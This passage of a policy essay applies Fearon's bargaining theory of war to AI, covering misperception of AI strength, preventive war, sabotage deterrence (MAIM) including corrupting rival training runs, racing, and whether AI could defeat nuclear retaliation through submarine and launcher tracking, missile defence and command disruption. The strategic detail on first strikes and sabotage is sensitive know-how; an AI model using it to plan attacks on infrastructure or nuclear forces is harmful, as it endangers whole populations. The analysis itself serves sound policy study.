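| 70% | 40% | 60 | 50 | None |
| 40% | 70% | 30 | 80 | 50 |

The war would cause the two sides combined losses equal to 20 per cent of the prize's value, so they can still settle if their estimates of the chance of victory differ by up to 20 percentage points. If each side's losses equalled 40 per cent, their estimates could differ by up to 80 points. Hidden AI capabilities should therefore matter most in disputes where leaders expect to lose little by fighting.

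The direction of the error matters as much as its size. When each side overrates the other, as in the bottom row, the range of deals both would accept grows. This may help explain why the missile gap did not lead to war. American leaders greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force, and Soviet leaders knew how small it was, so neither side had grounds for confidence.

Rivals who disagree about their relative strength could in principle compare what they know. According to Fearon, they often don't because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A government may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide its strength so that the opponent can't prepare.

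His example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army, which had little combat experience. Most historians of the war think Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of the army, and explaining Japan's plan of attack would have spoiled it. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the same difficulty for a state that has secretly broken into a rival's network.

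Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this reasoning to AI. Because AI is hard to count and test, they expect rivals to draw different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. They also expect the risk of miscalculation to be greatest in a crisis, when leaders must decide quickly while facing huge amounts of AI-generated data.

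Part of this problem would remain even if both sides shared all their data. Fearon distinguishes disagreement caused by private information from disagreement caused by complexity, where analysts reach different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose A shows B the complete test results for its drone software. A's analysts may think the tests resemble combat, while B's analysts may think new camouflage would defeat the software within a week. Only experience could settle that disagreement, since both sides already have the same data.

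Fearon himself doubted that hidden military strength often causes wars. If it did, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude that a rival who refuses to back down is stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear example. Leaders do often revise their view of how willing a rival is to fight. He suggested that disagreements about strength might come more from people's limited ability to judge complicated questions than from hidden information. If so, AI's complexity would be a bigger concern than the secrecy around it.

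### Rivals who agree about strength and still fight

A government can know exactly how strong its rival is without knowing how much the rival is prepared to lose. Suppose A and B both want something worth 100 and agree that A has a 55 per cent chance of winning a war over it, but A doesn't know whether B's losses from fighting would be 10 or 20. To avoid war, B would let A have up to 65 if those losses would be 10, and up to 75 if they would be 20.

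If A asks for 65, B accepts whether its costs are high or low. If A asks for 75, B accepts if its costs are high but fights if they are low, which leaves A with its war value of 45. Suppose A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B's costs are high. Asking for 75 is then worth 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 45 = 67.5 to A on average. This is more than 65, so A makes the larger demand, knowing that it carries a one-in-four risk of war.

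B could say that it would lose little by fighting, but it would say the same if it would lose a lot. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Even if Jagow had known everything about the Russian army, he still would not have known whether Russia meant its warning.

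An advantage to striking first can also rule out every stable deal. Suppose A would win 70 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 40 per cent of the time if B did. A needs at least 60 to refrain from attacking, and B will concede at most 50. These are the same figures as in the example of two confident rivals, but here neither side is mistaken. Hidden access to a rival's networks creates some of this pressure to strike first, because a state that waits may lose the access when defenders find it.

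Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes war by itself. Europe's governments had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

None of these mechanisms makes war certain. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and he compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Most disputes between states end without war, even though nearly all involve private information and incentives to bluff. Evidence that AI adds to these problems therefore indicates a higher risk of war but does not show how much higher.

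### When one side expects to fall behind

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive war because it thinks an opponent is about to attack and wants to strike first.

To see when a preventive war could make sense, suppose the present is worth 100 and the future 300. Each side loses 20 by fighting, and the winner takes everything from then on. B has a 50 per cent chance of winning today, so war now is worth 0.5 × 400 − 20 = 180 to B.

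If B waits and its chance of winning falls to 20 per cent, a later war will be worth only 0.2 × 300 − 20 = 40 to B. A will be the stronger side by then and need not leave B more than that. Even if A hands over the whole 100 now to prevent an attack, B gets at most 140 from peace, so it does better to attack.

If B's chance will fall only to 40 per cent, a later war is worth 0.4 × 300 − 20 = 100 to B, and B can get up to 200 from peace. A can then prevent war by giving B at least 80 of the present 100. With these numbers, B has a reason to attack only if it expects its chance to fall below one third.

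B's chance can fall slowly to 20 per cent without giving B a reason to fight. Suppose the future consists of three periods worth 100 each, and B's chance falls by ten points from one period to the next.

| Period | B's chance of winning | Value to B of war then | Most B can get without war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 180 | 200 |
| 2 | 40% | 100 | 140 |
| 3 | 30% | 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 100 |

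At every stage A can offer B more than B would get from a war, because B never loses much bargaining power in one step. If that power fell from 50 to 20 per cent between the first two periods, B would again have a reason to attack.

Fearon's own version of the model has no last period, and B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and c is B's cost of war, measured against one period's prize. δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight the two states give to each period compared with the one before. When δ is close to 1, leaders care almost as much about the distant future as about today, and the right-hand side becomes very small. A moderate cost of war then does little to deter B, because B bears it once but would suffer from its weaker position in every later period.

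A cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, because no court or police force can enforce that promise and A will gain by breaking it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Even if B does not expect A to attack later, it may fear the peace terms it will have to accept.

Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise never to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but both governments knew that Austria would have to put up with more pressure once Russia was stronger. German leaders still seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria have its way over Serbia. Fearon therefore thinks the wish to fight before Russia grew stronger made them much more willing to risk a war, but did not cause the war by itself.

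He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Counterexamples from the nuclear age include two large shifts in power that the United States foresaw. After 1945 the United States expected to lose its monopoly on atomic bombs but did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but the United States did not attack it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

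### Why AI might cause an unusually fast shift

Most writers who fear a preventive war over AI are thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe it as a way to speed up every later military invention. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

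They distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with what they call subnuclear dominance could defeat its rivals' conventional forces or wreck their infrastructure, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly would also be safe from nuclear retaliation. In the example, subnuclear dominance might cut B's chance from 50 to 20 per cent in a conventional dispute, and a strategic monopoly would cut it to nearly zero in any dispute.

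Delaney thinks commitment problems are the more serious of Fearon's two mechanisms in the case of AI. He estimates that a state which develops superintelligence alone has a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Other governments could normally punish a state that broke a treaty, for instance by cutting its trade, but they could do little to one with that much power. If the leading state could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave others alone, its rivals would have much less reason to risk a war. Delaney's percentage is a personal judgement, and nobody can test it on existing AI systems.

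Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. They may also be unable to destroy a rival's AI programme, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over the other's apparently harmless computing.

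Whether B attacks or waits depends heavily on how much damage it expects from war. Even if B expected its chance of winning to fall from 50 per cent to zero, it would still prefer to wait if the damage to it exceeded 100, a quarter of everything at stake in the example. A nuclear war would do more damage than almost any prize is worth, provided that both sides could still retaliate. But a leader who believed that the country's independence was at stake would value the future much more. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They think a government would be most likely to do so again if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

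Taiwan makes the problem worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Fearon argues that territory is especially hard to bargain over when it is a source of military power, because conceding it makes the other side stronger in future bargaining. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Similarly, a concession over Taiwan that looks modest today could change which side has the chips, and therefore the stronger AI, in later disputes.

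Chips are easier to divide. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by sharing or limiting the sources of its new strength. European powers once did this by letting their rivals gain matching amounts of territory. The US government has allowed the American company Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. Whatever the motive, such sales would slow the kind of shift in power that makes preventive war attractive.

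### Threatening sabotage instead of war

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival close to a dangerous advance could secretly corrupt the training of the rival's model. If that failed, it could damage the rival's computers or, at the extreme, attack the data centre. Each state would know that its bid would probably fail, so none would try.

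"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states would have two reasons to intervene against a rival's AI project. The rival might succeed and then dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, itself included. The paper calls the resulting deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and argues that it already exists among the leading AI states, since data centres are fairly easy to disrupt. To keep the arrangement stable, it recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, allow rivals some view into data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

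In Fearon's model, sabotage might appeal to B. Suppose B loses 10 by carrying it out but keeps its chance of winning a war at 50 per cent, and the two states then share everything equally. B ends up with 200 − 10 = 190, compared with 180 from war and at most 140 from waiting while A pulls ahead.

If sabotage fails and B discovers this only after A has pulled ahead, B gets at most 140 − 10 = 130. Sabotage would then have to work more than five times in six to be better for B than war. The main objections to MAIM are about whether anyone could be that confident of success.

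According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat would require clearly stated red lines that rivals could check, such as a ban on training a model beyond a certain level of cyber ability. States would also need the means and a believable will to carry out the threat. Red lines are hard to draw for a technology whose civilian and military uses overlap. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a model's cyber ability tends to rise with its general programming skill, and developers often learn how good a model is only after training it.

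B must also find the project. The AI Frontiers essay on superintelligence deterrence makes this difficulty its main objection. Pruet and colleagues warn that important advances could happen in a small data centre. A state that expected sabotage would also have good reason to hide its work or spread it over many sites. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave a saboteur with no obvious target.

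*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that companies would have to protect their models well enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so well that foreign governments couldn't watch and sabotage them. A company that improved its defences against thieves could unintentionally weaken the arrangement by shutting those governments out too.

Sabotage might also start the war it was supposed to prevent. The same paper calls the destruction of data centres a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and notes that most past sabotage took place in wartime. Iran did not respond with armed force to Stuxnet, the cyberattack on its nuclear programme, but it had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than the states that reportedly attacked it. The attack also delayed Iran's programme without ending it. China or the United States would probably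 rebuild too, so the other side would have to repeat the sabotage, risking retaliation each time.

Preparations for sabotage would be dangerous even if nobody acted on them. A state that wanted to corrupt a training run would have to break into the developer's network well beforehand. Buchanan argues that a victim who discovers a cyber intrusion can't easily tell what the intruder is there to do. American officials who discovered Chinese access to a data centre might take it for ordinary espionage, part of a deterrent, or the first step in an attack.

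Deterrence could also protect essential AI infrastructure. Hatz reviews a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks it, which might let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. MAIM, by contrast, depends on data centres staying vulnerable to attack. Protecting them would help a state that mainly feared sabotage, but not one that feared what its rival was building.

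Peter Wildeford and Delaney criticised Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in an April 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. MAIM is more convincing as an account of what a frightened government might be tempted to do than as a stable arrangement. Its supporters' requirements, which include a rival agreeing to let others look into its data centres, assume much of the trust that the threat of sabotage is meant to replace.

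### Racing and promises of restraint

A government that fears a sudden shift could also try to be the one that gains from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the case for doing this in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. They set out how supporters of racing see the choice, with A's payoff first in each pair. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

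| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

On these figures, A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 although both could have had 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the figures leave out much of the danger of racing, including preventive war and the loss of human control over AI. If those dangers lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each state would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. They accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they don't think that is the current situation. Rendall and colleagues likewise see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, though they warn that American talk of a race could push it to try. *Are we Doomed to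 an AI Race* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Keeping pace with a rival may be less stabilising than *The Age of AI* suggests. Hatz summarises a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a race for a patent. In the model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and investing in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner. A small gap limits how far either state can suddenly fall behind, but it also gives both a reason to hurry.

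The leading state could try to solve the commitment problem directly by reassuring its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not abuse a decisive AI advantage over them. The paper concludes that this would be difficult if rivals were very confident that the United States would both gain the advantage and abuse it. It predicts that reassurance would work much better on rivals who are unsure, since a modest amount may be enough to keep them from attacking.

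Delaney mentions that much better lie detection could help leaders show that they mean to keep a treaty, and that developers could build AI that refuses to help its own government overpower other countries. A rival would still have to believe that the refusal was genuine and that nobody could remove it later, and inspecting another state's software is difficult.

### When uncertainty makes leaders cautious

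Uncertainty can also discourage war. Fearon notes that some military technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely. If leaders care most about survival, such technology will make war less attractive to them, even if their average chance of winning stays the same.

Untested AI could widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100, war would leave each of them 10 worse off, and they agree that A has a 55 per cent chance of winning. A would accept as little as 45, and B would let A have up to 65. If the risk of sudden collapse worries each side as much as losing another 10, A would accept as little as 35 and B would let A have up to 75, which doubles the range from 20 to 40.

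Doubt about whether an AI project will succeed also weakens the motive for preventive war. In the earlier example, B attacks if it is sure that its chance of winning will fall from 50 to 20 per cent. Suppose B thinks A's AI project has only a one-in-four chance of causing that fall and will otherwise leave the balance unchanged. A later war is worth 130 to B if the project fails and 40 if it succeeds, or 107.5 on average. B can also get up to 100 in the present by waiting, which brings the total value of waiting to as much as 207.5, while war now is still worth only 180. B has a reason to attack only if it thinks the project has a better than 56 per cent chance of success. Doubt of the kind that *Demonstrating Restraint* considers realistic could therefore be very useful in discouraging an attack.

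Governments get this benefit only if they recognise their own uncertainty. A commander who trusted software as overconfident as the US Air Force's experimental target-recognition system would become bolder. Secrecy also encourages boldness, because a government knows its own hidden strengths in detail but can only guess at its rival's. A careful leader would allow for this gap in knowledge, as leaders do in Fearon's model, but the Russian government of 1904 did not.

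The effect of uncertainty about AI's military performance probably depends on who is deciding. Military staff who have watched their software fail in realistic exercises have reason to be careful, while leaders who have seen only successful demonstrations lack that reason and may have little time in a crisis to ask what the demonstrations left out.

More openness would not always be safe either. Delaney expects common knowledge of AI capabilities to reduce the risk of war on balance, but warns that a government might become more alarmed when it learns how far a rival has got. In the example, if inspectors confirmed that A's project would succeed, B's estimate of that chance would rise from one in four to near certainty, giving B a reason to attack. Openness helps when rivals are overconfident about their current position, but it may do harm when it shows one of them that it faces a steep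 decline.

### How quickly AI could change military strength

People who fear a sudden shift assume that better AI would quickly increase military strength. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, who returned to the subject in a 2025 essay, and Paul Scharre doubt this. Even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production, and an army then has to learn how to use it. If this took years, the slower state's decline would be more like the gradual one, in which B never had a reason to attack.

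Ukraine's experience gives some support to this view. It began buying AI-guided drones in 2024, but large-scale use followed only in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine was fighting for its survival, so a peacetime military would probably take longer.

Some gains do not depend on new manufacturing. Once an army has drones, better software can raise their success rate overnight, and a cyber capability may need no new hardware. The slow-diffusion argument is therefore strongest for ships, aircraft and missile defences and weakest for software that runs on machines a state already owns. The argument might also fail if AI sped up research and manufacturing. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of those asked thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people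 at most tasks.

Governments must act on the shift in the balance of power they expect, which may never happen. When the British Admiralty overestimated Germany's future fleet in 1909, Britain ordered more ships, because it could outbuild Germany and had time to do so. A government that similarly overestimated a rival's AI might believe that it had only months to respond and that no amount of spending would let it catch up.

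## Whether AI could remove the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack

The threat of nuclear retaliation limits what a great power can gain from better AI. The United States is far richer than Russia and has stronger conventional forces, but it cannot make Russia give up anything its leaders consider vital, because they could respond with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this argument on the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026. If AI removed a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, this limit would disappear.

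An attacker could try to remove a rival's ability to retaliate in three ways. It could find and destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could shoot down the missiles that survived. Or it could disrupt nuclear command and control, so that the order to retaliate never reached the weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive all three, though an attacker would presumably combine them.

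### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a state has 100 truck-mounted launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a chance p of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance that no launcher survives is then p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
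| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A weapon that works nine times in ten is very good by ordinary military standards, but an attacker who used it against a nuclear arsenal would almost certainly leave several missiles intact. To destroy a launcher, the attacker must find it, track it until the warhead arrives, and hit it. If each step works 97 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works only 91 per cent of the time. To reach 99.9 per cent overall, each step would have to work about 99.97 per cent of the time.

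A second type of nuclear force makes the task harder. If the state also has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each, the attacker has a 66 per cent chance of sinking all four. With a 37 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers, its chance of destroying all the launchers and submarines is 24 per cent.

All these figures assume that successes and failures are independent, which is unlikely if one AI system guides the whole attack. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the system works and the attacker destroys all 100 launchers, and a 5 per cent chance that the system fails to recognise new camouflage and half of them survive. On average, 2.5 launchers survive. If each launcher's survival were independent of the others', an attack with that average would have only an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all. With a single system guiding the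 attack, the chance is 95 per cent, but if the system fails, the attacker faces 50 missiles.

The defender can also suffer a failure that affects all its launchers at once. Suppose the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher and a 20 per cent chance of blocking the launch order to all the survivors. The chance of no retaliation then rises from 0.003 per cent to 20 per cent, even though ten launchers survive on average. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the danger of an AI system becoming a single point of failure as one of three main factors in nuclear risk, along with the role left to humans and whether AI favours attack or defence.

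Strategists disagree about how many surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, the usual academic view is that if ten of 100 missiles survived, they would still be devastating, so an attacker gains little by destroying the other 90. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been part of American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who accepts this argument might attack, or threaten to, even if a first strike would be far from perfect.

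### Finding submarines

One surviving missile submarine may be enough to retaliate. Winter-Levy says a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would want to destroy every missile submarine at sea at almost the same time.

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly search for submarines by listening. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but the ocean distorts it, ships add noise, and designers have spent decades making submarines quieter. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, writes that the distances at which submarines can detect each other by sound seem to be shrinking despite better signal processing.

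To find a submarine, AI would have to detect a very faint pattern by combining sonar with other evidence, such as the slight disturbance that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. A program set to report fainter signals will catch more submarines but also raise more false alarms, each of which an aircraft or ship has to check. No algorithm can recover a sound that has faded completely into the background noise.

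Some writers hope to avoid the problem of listening for submarines by searching for them from space. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Satellites with lasers would help in clear weather, and he says some of these could detect a submarine up to 200 metres down.

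A submarine's wake is a weak clue to its location. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of only 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect these if its operators already knew where to look, but its images are about ten times coarser when it scans a large area. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would leave no detectable waves, and a missile submarine on patrol seldom needs to move fast.

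Pimpale accepts that satellites would only occasionally spot submarines, and expects underwater drones to track them continuously. The drones would have to be quiet, stay at sea for months and report what they found, although radio hardly works underwater. Horowitz thinks their limited size and power will make this difficult. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would take so many sensors that navies would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

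Researchers disagree about whether missile submarines will stay hard to detect in the long run. The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), which describes a study done there, judged that the submarines' advantages were likely to disappear. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) considers a serious threat to them highly unlikely in the coming decades. Among quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, he found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection, and he expects that improvement to be gradual.

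Cote (2019) stresses that the answer also depends on whose submarines are hiding, who is hunting them and where. American submarines can sail straight into tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and must pass close to American allies to reach the open sea, so they mostly stay in waters near home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them.

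To hunt a rival's submarines, American attack submarines would have to enter those defended waters. Stefanick counts 96 American attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. He expects new sensor technology to help the defender before it helps the attacker, because sensors are much easier to install and maintain near home than off a rival's coast. He concludes that all three powers' submarines will probably remain able to retaliate for at least 20 years.

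Decoys, such as underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine, can add to the confusion. But a fleet can be more exposed than its owner knows, as the Soviet fleet was in the 1960s, when American forces secretly tracked many of its submarines.

### Finding missiles on trucks

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks. *Discretion Assured* (Withington, 2022) describes how Russian launchers would scatter into the countryside in a crisis and keep moving, stopping only briefly to fire.

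Ordinary satellite cameras cannot follow nuclear forces all the time because the cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Over land, they have both about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that a satellite camera could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but radar satellites have been very expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising this to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

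Radar satellites are now much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram satellites that cost $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these can survey about 1% as much area per orbit as the satellites in the 2007 study, so the saving is smaller than the difference in price. Still, they think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

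AI would then have to recognise launchers in more images than people could examine. Winter-Levy considers this a natural use of AI, since states probably have many pictures of launchers, including some from public parades. According to a summary of their argument in War on the Rocks, Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson are more doubtful, because pictures of launchers are rare compared with pictures of the commercial trucks a program must distinguish them from.

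Even a program with a low error rate may report too many false launchers. If a country has 300,000 heavy trucks and 100 launchers, a program that mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a launcher will report 300 false launchers along with the real ones. More images from different angles would remove some of these errors, but not if the country has disguised its launchers well. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle looked exactly like a common truck.

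The attacker also has to hit a target that may have moved. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive. If the attacker fires and immediately loses sight of the launcher, the launcher could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres by the time the warhead lands. If one warhead destroys launchers within 5 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 16 to cover that circle. Pimpale thinks a flight time of ten minutes is possible for missiles fired on a low path from submarines 2,000 kilometres away. The circle would then shrink to about 140 square kilometres, and two or three warheads might be enough.

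AI could help an attacker even without perfect tracking, by narrowing the search area so that fewer warheads are needed to cover it. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) questioned whether a proposed American space radar could track China's launchers persistently. But he thought the launchers' survival was not guaranteed, because the United States had so many nuclear weapons.

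A country with mobile missile launchers has cheap ways to counter satellite tracking. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so launchers can move when none is overhead. Crews can also hide launchers under bridges or in tunnels, hang nets over stretches of road, jam the satellites' radar and build decoys. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis, estimated that a radar system able to track mobile launchers would need at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to countermeasures that were inexpensive or already available. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* likewise concludes that simple changes in how launchers operate can keep them safe today.

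Decoys are a particular problem for the attacker because they use up warheads. An attacker that aims two warheads at each target needs 200 to cover 100 launchers, but 2,000 if the owner adds 900 convincing decoys. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, as the treaty counted them. Decoys only help if they move, heat up and communicate like real launchers, which makes them more expensive than inflatable copies.

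### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. Suppose ten missiles survive and an interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all ten is 11 per cent. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile and their failures are independent, the chance rises to 66 per cent.

Decoys also increase the number of interceptors a defence needs. A long-range warhead spends most of its flight in space, where there is no air to slow down a light balloon, so the balloon travels alongside the heavy warhead. If each of the ten missiles releases one warhead and nine decoys that the defence cannot tell apart from it, the defence must fire at 100 objects and, at two interceptors per object, needs 200 interceptors. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend its territory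 against long-range missiles.

AI could help to tell warheads from decoys by small differences in heat or movement, and it could predict a missile's path faster. But it would have to learn from examples, and a rival has good reason to hide its best decoys. Winter-Levy adds that if the rival knew others were watching its missile tests, it could make the tests misleading so that the observers' software learned the wrong signs.

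Pimpale suggests putting tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, a much larger version of Brilliant Pebbles, an American idea from the 1980s. The interceptors could attack missiles soon after launch, before any decoys separated. But at any moment most would be out of reach, because satellites in low orbits circle the Earth about every 90 minutes. If one in 1,000 were within reach when a launch began, only 20 of a fleet of 20,000 could attack missiles fired together from one region.

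The United States is pursuing space-based interceptors as part of its Golden Dome missile defence programme. In May 2025, President Trump put the programme's cost at $175 billion. Winter-Levy cited a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Cost is central to Pimpale's argument. If an additional missile costs $1 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $10 million, the attacker can overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, but only for the leading country. If its interceptors cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building more missiles would no longer help the rival.

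Pimpale's own evidence supports a reduction smaller than tenfold. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration about a fifth. If AI made all of this free, 31 to 51 per cent of spending would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. He points out that the remainder also includes office work and overpriced components, and that defence firms have more paperwork to automate. But a tenfold reduction would still require eliminating about two-thirds to four-fifths of the remaining cost, which includes welding, assembly and materials.

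States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and President Putin said in October 2025 that it had passed a test. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could also try to hide weapons near a rival's ports before a war. Both options seem slower and less reliable than missiles, but even a perfect missile defence would not stop them.

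### Disrupting nuclear command and control

The third route would leave the weapons intact but block the order to use them. Lalwani says the American command system has more than 150 parts, including radars, satellites, command posts and radio links. An attacker could use AI to track mobile command posts, guide weapons against satellites or search for flaws in the software that carries warnings and orders.

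Better sensors would make some of these targets only a little more vulnerable, because they don't rely much on secrecy for protection. A bunker 700 metres underground might survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew where it was. Aircraft can also serve as command posts, and the curvature of the Earth hides them from distant ground radars.

Cyberattack is the hardest threat to judge. British tests in 2026 showed that AI systems have improved very quickly at breaking into networks. But the test networks had no defenders, and nuclear command systems are probably among the best protected networks. Winter-Levy emphasises that an attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery. It would instead have to build a model of a system whose details are secret, and rely on that model in a war it could lose within an hour.

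A cyberattack that only caused a delay might still be useful, because ten minutes of confusion could keep mobile launchers in their garages until the warheads arrived. Cyber operations are therefore most dangerous in combination with the other two routes. They can also encourage false confidence, because when one state has secretly entered its rival's network, the two will have different ideas about who would win.

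New technology also helps the defender. American forces have relied on a small number of communication and warning satellites in high orbits, which makes each one an attractive target. Fetter and Sankaran suggest adding large numbers of small satellites in low orbits. By April 2024 SpaceX, an American rocket company, was operating more than 5,800 Starlink communication satellites and could launch replacements 60 at a time. An attacker could destroy dozens of these satellites without cutting communications.

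States can also arrange for retaliation without an order from the capital. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. Cutting the submarine's communications might therefore not prevent a launch, and could be one of the signs that lead the commander to open the letter.

### Whether sensing or deception will improve faster

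Some scholars think hidden nuclear forces were already vulnerable before recent advances in AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press dispute the belief that a large, dispersed arsenal is easy to protect. More accurate weapons make hardened silos easier to destroy, and better sensors make mobile forces easier to find. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) similarly describes a growing American ability to attack other countries' nuclear forces, including mobile ones.

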